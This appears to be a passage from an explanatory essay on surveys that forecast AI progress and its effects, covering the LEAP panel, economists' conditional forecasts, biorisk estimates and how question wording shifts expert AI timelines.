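Forecasts varied widely around these medians. On drug sales, a quarter of the experts answered 10% or less and another quarter answered 50% or more. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts where "more progress" has a clear meaning, and more on 21%. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

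The self-driving question shows how much reasoning can lie behind a single number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he began by checking definitions and whether companies other than Waymo would publish usable data. He then assumed that the share of trips would roughly double every year from 0.27% in late 2024:

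0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030

The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. But the experts forecast only 20% for 2030, so they disagreed with Mayland much more about the next two years than about the end of the decade. Mayland attributed the gap to others underrating regulation and the work of expanding from city to city.

Sometimes a question's resolution rules matter more than the trend in AI progress. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030, compared with the median expert's forecast of about 20% for 2030. In September 2026,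 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems that its AI had found, but the Clay Institute can't accept it before September 2028. A forecast near zero for 2027 will probably earn an excellent score, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do by then.

### What changes when the same people answer again

Two separate surveys can give similar averages even if many people have changed their minds in opposite directions. Only a panel can reveal these changes, because it surveys the same people each time. Researchers can also tell panel members how accurate they were and see whether their later forecasts improve, and can check whether members with good short-term records hold different long-term views.

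The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and by another 4% before the third. If the experts who drop out have different opinions from those who stay, the panel's average can shift even if no one has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both rounds avoids this problem.

In its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Institute used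 these probabilities to calculate the average level each person expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved the most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. The public hardly moved, so the gap between the public and the experts grew. The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest also changed, from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

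A rise of a fifth of a level is small for nine months in which AI progressed a great deal. But about a quarter of those who answered both surveys changed their forecast by more than a full level, 15% upward and 11% downward, and most of that movement canceled out. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small net rise.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panelist Benjamin Todd (2026) compares his own answers with other people's forecasts and with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, joined LEAP in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members.

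| Question | Group forecasts | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75%, public 50%, by end of 2030 | 32% by end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% in 2026; 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
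| Work assisted by generative AI | Most expected 4% at end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Every group forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, partly because of which questions can be checked this early. Only the question about work has reached its date. When a question asks for the highest score by 2030, a record set in 2026 can prove a forecast too low, but nothing can prove one too high until 2030 ends. Early results therefore make forecasters look more cautious than a full set might, but this doesn't explain why the misses are so large.

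FrontierMath is the clearest case. The best score was 19% when panelists answered, and a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less by the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected at least 90% by then. The score reached 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 94% nine months later. The 2025 score already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. His forecast was also below the 40% that AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, although he answered at least seven months after they did.

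Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on an S-shaped curve it is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

A rough calculation shows how much the second point matters. Instead of the score, take the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one unsolved:

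odds = score / (100 − score)

The best FrontierMath score was about 2% in November 2024, or odds of 0.02. By August 2025 it was 19%, or odds of 0.23, so the odds had grown about 11.5 times in nine months. If they had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached 41% at the end of 2025 and 89% in September 2026. Adding 17 percentage points every nine months instead gives 27% and 44% for those dates. The first method comes very close to what happened, but two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and it's easy to choose the right curve afterward.

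Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest category of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When panelists answered, the best models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The forecasts were clearly too low, but the size of the miss is uncertain because each problem adds almost 7 points.

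The time-horizon forecasts went out of date the fastest. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. Todd wrote in October that his forecast of 6 hours seemed on track, which would be far above all three medians.

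The time horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by December. That is close to the average pace since 2019, so the median expert was in effect predicting that the old trend would hold, even though progress was considerably faster at the time.

In the forecasts about AI's spread at work, panelists saw a baseline of 2%, and most expected it to double to 4% by the end of 2025. The result was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues later revised the baseline, which was for November 2024, to a range with a midpoint of about 4.1%. If that figure is right, the share grew by only 39%, so panelists overestimated the growth rate even though they underestimated the level.

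Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic about only one subject, revenue. His median of $225 billion could prove too high, though he still counts the result as within his range. He counts the results on three of the five subjects as within his ranges and the other two as far above them. He says his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025, once he had corrected the two mistakes.

### Jobs and growth

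In early 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and it has not. This is the main subject on which forecasts of little change have been accurate so far.

The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more. The typical panelist therefore expected job growth to slow, but did not expect anything close to the replacement of all jobs by 2030, a prediction Elon Musk has called about right. The forecasts cover only the number of jobs. A recession or an aging workforce could also produce 2% growth, and the Institute planned a separate survey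 on what AI itself would change.

Entry-level hiring may give an earlier signal. At the 15 top technology companies, people with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to be 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%. Some panelists attributed the fall to AI and others to the state of the economy. If entry-level hiring stays low, the forecast will be correct, but that won't show which explanation is right.

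Forecasts that AI will have small effects are difficult to confirm early. A new model can prove a benchmark forecast wrong on the day it's released, but companies may take years to reorganize around it. Several panelists argued that companies adapt slowly, and one wrote that when AI speeds up part of a process, the parts it can't do become more important bottlenecks. Two years of small effects are consistent with that view, but also with a larger effect that has yet to arrive.

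### Forecasting what the panel will say

The most criticized question was about AI progress as a whole. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened when surveyed at the end of 2030.

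The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen. They also used the 23% as evidence that experts expected much slower progress than AI company leaders did.

A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster might be almost certain that a candidate will win with 55% of the vote, so it would be wrong to report this as a 55% chance of winning. The next table shows two imaginary panelists who give the same answer to LEAP's question.

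| | Panelist A | Panelist B |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 95% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | 15% | 5% |
| Average share expected | 23% | 23% |

For panelist A, the calculation is:

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%

For panelist B, it is:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 20% + 3% = 23%

B thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as A does, but expects the panel to be divided about it. A and B give identical answers, so nobody can tell from the answers what either of them believes about AI.

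The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalized the square of the error, so both panelists should report the average of 23%. If it had penalized the absolute error, A should have answered 15% and B 5%, because those are the results each thinks most likely. Few people would work this out during a survey, particularly after reading more than three pages of scenarios.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal set out this criticism in detail after another reader noticed the problem. He argued that the paper mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel will choose it. If the researchers confused them, respondents probably did too, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The Institute corrected the paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert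 expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A direct question might then have no clear answer to score, whereas votes can be counted. They also argued that their main findings rested on several other questions. Both points are fair, but the new wording can't recover what respondents meant. Those who misread the question may have given their own probability, while those who read it correctly forecast the vote, so the 23% is an average of different quantities. As titotal suggested, the Institute could have also asked for each person's own probability, without scoring it.

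Another weakness of the scenarios was that anyone who expected less progress than the slow one described still had to count it as the closest match. The original paper described slow progress as a plateau near current abilities, but that scenario included AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Some panelists, however, thought the slow scenario had already happened, and one dismissed the rapid scenario as "unhinged".

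### Timelines in the spring of 2026

In its eighth survey, the Institute made better use of the panel's future judgment by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A probability suits this question because the event either happens or doesn't. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

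The median expert gave an 80% chance. Panelists also said when it would happen if it happened at all, and here the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute summarized the experts' view as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

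| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This result is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people. The changes the Institute measured between 2025 and 2026 were in AI's expected importance, so the result doesn't show whether timelines became shorter or longer.

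The panel's nearer-term forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. That implies a doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, then one about every two and a half to three years. Panelists may have expected a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

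An earlier round asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. The measure was ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with a superforecaster result from 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to pass that result by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its short summary, the Institute called superforecasters the most bullish group.

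Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that this summary left out caveats in the full report. Many superforecasters expected AI to win early because they thought the test favored it. Many of the test's questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to figures helps more than judgment does. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their staying ahead of AI. Its objection is still sound, because someone can expect AI to pass a test soon and doubt that passing it would mean much.

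## Surveys that ask what follows if AI reaches a given capability

An ordinary forecast of AI's effects mixes two beliefs together. A prediction of economic growth in 2030, for example, depends both on how good the forecaster thinks AI will be by then and on what she thinks such AI would do to the economy. Conditional questions separate the two. They ask people to suppose that AI has reached a stated level and to forecast what follows. If people also say how likely that level is, their answers should fit together like this:

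overall forecast = (chance AI gets there × forecast if it does) + (chance it doesn't × forecast if it doesn't)

Imagine two forecasters who both expect the economy to grow by 2.8% a year. One thinks rapid AI progress is fairly likely but would add only modestly to growth:

0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 2% = 1.6% + 1.2% = 2.8%

The other thinks rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy:

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 1.0% + 1.8% = 2.8%

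A survey that asked only about growth would show the two forecasters agreeing. But if news about AI led both to raise their probability of rapid progress by 20 percentage points, the first would raise her growth forecast by 0.4 points and the second by 1.6. New benchmark records would make little difference to the first forecaster, so changing her mind would take evidence about how businesses use AI.

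### The economists' survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put conditional questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The authors come from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

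The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. Of those 147, 26 turned out not to meet the criteria. The researchers had hoped to recruit 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, but recruited only two. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, which made little difference to most results.

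Respondents read three descriptions, much like LEAP's, of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Makes rapid but not revolutionary advances in labs with human assistants | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
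| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, plus the film version and the contracts |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but not how widely people use it. A respondent could therefore accept the rapid scenario and still assume that law or habit would keep AI out of most workplaces.

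Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. This wording avoids the confusion between probabilities and shares of votes that spoiled LEAP's version of the question. However, the researchers also showed respondents LEAP's average expected shares of votes (29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid). Those figures could have anchored respondents' answers, though the answers for slow and rapid progress were far from them.

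| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These probabilities predate most of the progress of 2026. The conditional forecasts should go out of date more slowly, because they don't depend on how likely the condition is.

The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Overall" means their actual expectation, with all their uncertainty about AI included.

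| Outcome in the US | Recent value | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
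| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of annual growth in the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. No group's median forecast came close to the growth of around 30% a year that some writers have discussed. AI experts expected 5.3% a year around 2050 if progress is rapid.

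The unemployment forecasts leave out most of the expected change in employment, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If 55% of adults are in the labor force in 2050 and 6% of those are unemployed, about 52% of adults have jobs. The overall forecasts imply that about 55% of adults have jobs, even though the two unemployment rates differ by only one point.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. The economists expected labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They expected it to fall by 2.8 points even if progress is slow, largely because the population is aging. The researchers apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which gives 11 million, and round down. Strictly speaking, the result is the number of additional people outside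 the labor force rather than jobs lost.

The economists forecast that AI that outperforms most workers would add only a percentage point to growth. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an aging population. The researchers also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures displayed prominently beside each question.

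### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by extending LEAP's method for separating each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. They divided both the uncertainty and the disagreement into a part about which scenario would happen and a part about what would happen within a scenario.

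| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual doubt about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual doubt about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

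Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Their disagreement with each other is almost entirely about AI's effects. For growth in 2030, differing views on effects account for 16.1 of the 16.4 points of disagreement.

This doesn't mean the economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The last row is tiny because of how the two kinds of belief combine:

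disagreement about AI progress = variance of the probabilities × (difference in expected growth between scenarios)²

The published figures imply that growth in 2030 would differ by only about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the other two. Economists who expect so small a difference can disagree about how likely rapid progress is and still give similar growth forecasts. If they expected a difference of five points, the same disagreement about probabilities would add 25 times as much variance to their growth forecasts.

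So Cunningham could still be right about people who expect enormous effects. Karger and colleagues explain their method with a made-up example of two forecasters. One expects 8% growth if AI progress is rapid and gives rapid progress a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% growth and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of around 2% otherwise. Disagreement about AI progress then makes up 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects only 3%.

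The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about effects. The researchers had asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one category. Two economists who agree on the effects of each scenario but disagree on whether slow or moderate progress is more likely will therefore appear to disagree about effects. This probably matters little for growth in 2030. The median forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, and a rough calculation suggests that separating them would shift one or two of the 16.1 points.

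It could matter more for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and respondents had to imagine the next twenty years of progress for themselves. Some of the large disagreement about participation in 2050 may come from different assumptions about how good AI will be by then. The researchers acknowledge that people may have pictured the rapid scenario differently, for instance by assuming slower progress in robots than in software. They judge from the written explanations that this had a limited effect.

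A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP gave to its own panel in February 2026, provides some independent support for this conclusion. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the main survey's median. The LEAP economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was the same as the main survey's, at 2.5%, and their median forecast if progress is rapid was slightly lower than the main survey's, at 3.0%. The two groups had different members and were surveyed at different times, but it seems that economists can consider rapid AI progress much more likely without forecasting higher growth.

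### Epidemic risk and a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that applied the same approach to a much rarer event. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then did so again under each of thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One assumption was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on solving problems in laboratory work.

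| Supposition | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protections on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The experts expected the risk to increase fivefold if AI did well on the test, and thought safeguards could remove most of the danger from AI helping non-experts. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

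Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The Institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists did on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

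An overall risk of 0.3% is compatible with a risk of 1.5% under the condition only if the condition has at most a 20% chance of being met, since 0.20 × 1.5% equals 0.3%. The experts' two estimates fit together, because people who expected the milestone after 2030 would have given it a low chance of arriving by early 2026. Once it had arrived, they could stay consistent either by raising their overall estimate or by deciding that the milestone meant less than they had thought, so their estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now.

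A later survey suggests that forecasters took the second course. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts after o3 had passed the threshold. By then, OpenAI had also started treating its newest models as a high biological risk, as a precaution. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were made up of different people, so the result can't show whether anyone from the first had changed their mind. But if the fivefold increase had been a settled view in the field, the second panel's estimate should have been much higher.

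The second panel also forecast the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete practical laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
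| Actual share completing all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results is small enough to be due to chance, so AI that outscored virologists on a written test had not measurably helped beginners finish the work. The panel overestimated AI's effect, expecting it to more than double the beginners' success rate, whereas the first panel had underestimated how soon AI would pass the test.

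When 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Checking the "if" and the "then"

The epidemic forecasts are nearly impossible to check, whereas anyone can check whether AI has passed a test, often within months. Suppose one person puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. They give a year without an epidemic probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%, so such a year favors the first person's forecast by a factor of only 1.012. It would take about 250 such years to favor that forecast by 20 to 1. An epidemic would favor the second person's forecast by five to one.

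The economic forecasts are easier to check, because the government will publish the growth figures in 2030. But at most one of the three scenarios will come true. Forecasts that depend on the other two can't be scored, so respondents have less reason to think hard about them. If AI surpasses every programmer while robots still have trouble with dishwashers, it may be unclear which forecasts to score. An accurate forecast also wouldn't show that the forecaster understood AI's effects, since growth of 3.3% could have other causes.

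People may also treat the condition as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose AI has no effect on growth at all, but good economic times attract investment that speeds up AI. Growth is 3% in good times and 1% in bad times, which are equally likely. Rapid AI progress has a 30% chance in good times and a 10% chance in bad times. Rapid progress would then be a sign of good times, with a probability of 75%, and a perfectly rational forecaster would answer:

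if progress is rapid: 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 1% = 2.5%

if it is not: 0.44 × 3% + 0.56 × 1% = 1.9%

Her answers differ by 0.6 points even though AI contributes nothing. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from others in more than AI. The 10 million lost jobs are therefore an estimated difference between two kinds of future, and AI may not cause all of it.

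The same problem could explain why the first biology panel reacted so strongly to a test score. Early in 2025, its members were imagining a world in which AI had caught up with top virologists years earlier than they expected. They may reasonably have assumed that such AI would be good at many other things too, including helping beginners in the laboratory. That assumption would also help explain why their median risk estimate was slightly higher if AI succeeded on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, although two medians this close could differ by chance.

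Clearer instructions can reduce the problem. Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, and told respondents to consider each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. Without that instruction, a respondent might have assumed that Congress would guarantee everyone a job only during a severe recession, and so forecast low employment under the policy. With the instruction, the median economist expected a job guarantee to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points if AI progress is rapid. The guarantee had the support of 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public.

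Another remedy is to choose a condition closer to the outcome. In the second biology survey, respondents also considered a repeat of the experiment in 2026 with newer models. The median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if 25% of the beginners with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded, and at 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. Such a trial takes longer than running a benchmark, but it directly measures how much AI helps non-experts. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters expected the success rate with AI in such trials to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

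## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of wording

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI gives each respondent one of several versions of a question at random, which makes it possible to measure how much the wording affects the answers. Most forecasting surveys can't measure this because they give every respondent the same wording. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Seemingly minor changes in wording have moved the forecasts by decades.

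### Who answered, and what random assignment adds

Grace's team surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered five conferences and a journal. The team emailed about 20,000 people in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses. In a pilot, they offered one random group $50 and another group nothing. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

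Suppose respondents to one survey predict that AI will be able to do every task by 2050, while respondents to another predict that it will be able to do every occupation by 2110. The gap might come from the questions or from differences between the respondents. Randomly assigning people to the two questions gives both groups roughly the same mix of optimists and pessimists, professors and students. With hundreds of people in each group, a large gap must then come from the questions. AI Digest's respondents before and after the o3 announcement were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

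Random assignment makes the survey the best evidence on how wording changes AI forecasts, especially since the main effects have appeared in round after round. But random assignment can't show which wording better captures what respondents believe, or which forecast is closer to the truth.

The 2023 results are still the most widely quoted, but they date from the year GPT-4 came out and are not a reliable guide to what researchers think now.

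### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to think about what is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

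| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

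Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed. The two sets of questions differed in more than the definition, so the experiment measured the combined effect of all the differences. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the version about occupations first had to forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case just before answering could easily have led them to give a later date. They most often named computer and mathematical work (91 mentions), which is roughly what they do themselves. Some may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have ignored the instruction about adoption.

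A writer could therefore cite the same survey to show that researchers expect AI to outperform people at everything by the middle of this century, or not until the next. The results also depend on who answers. Half of AI Digest's respondents, using a definition of HLMI limited to cognitive tasks, expected it by 2030.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The survey also varied the question format. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated, for each, the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half saw three numbers of years and estimated the probability that AI would reach the milestone within each. Someone with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability distribution in either format.

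The next table gives the median answers from the data that *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed for AI Impacts.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
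| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, respondents who supplied years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to all the answers and found a similar gap, with a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040) for the first group and 34 years (by 2057) for the second. The mismatch between 40 and 50 years in the last row began as a mistake in 2016, which the team kept so the surveys would stay comparable.

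Wording also affects answers to more concrete questions. Among respondents asked for years, about 85% said retail sales would have an even chance of being automated by 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance given for 2043 was only 50%.

Nobody knows whether asking for dates or asking for probabilities produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give the two versions equal weight. One guess is that the answers differ because people with only a vague idea rely on the numbers in the question. Someone asked for a date for 90% has to name a point at which they would be nearly certain, and may be reluctant to write down a date a century away, while someone asked for the chance within the next 20 years can simply write a low number.

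The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had used one version in 2022 and the other in 2023, nobody could have told whether researchers had changed their minds or were responding to different wording. But it used the same mix both times, and even the version that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined result for 2022, so researchers' expectations had changed. Their forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

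### Will AI speed up its own development?

Three more questions, again assigned at random, were about the idea behind *AI 2027*, that if AI systems did most research, technology, including AI, would advance much faster.

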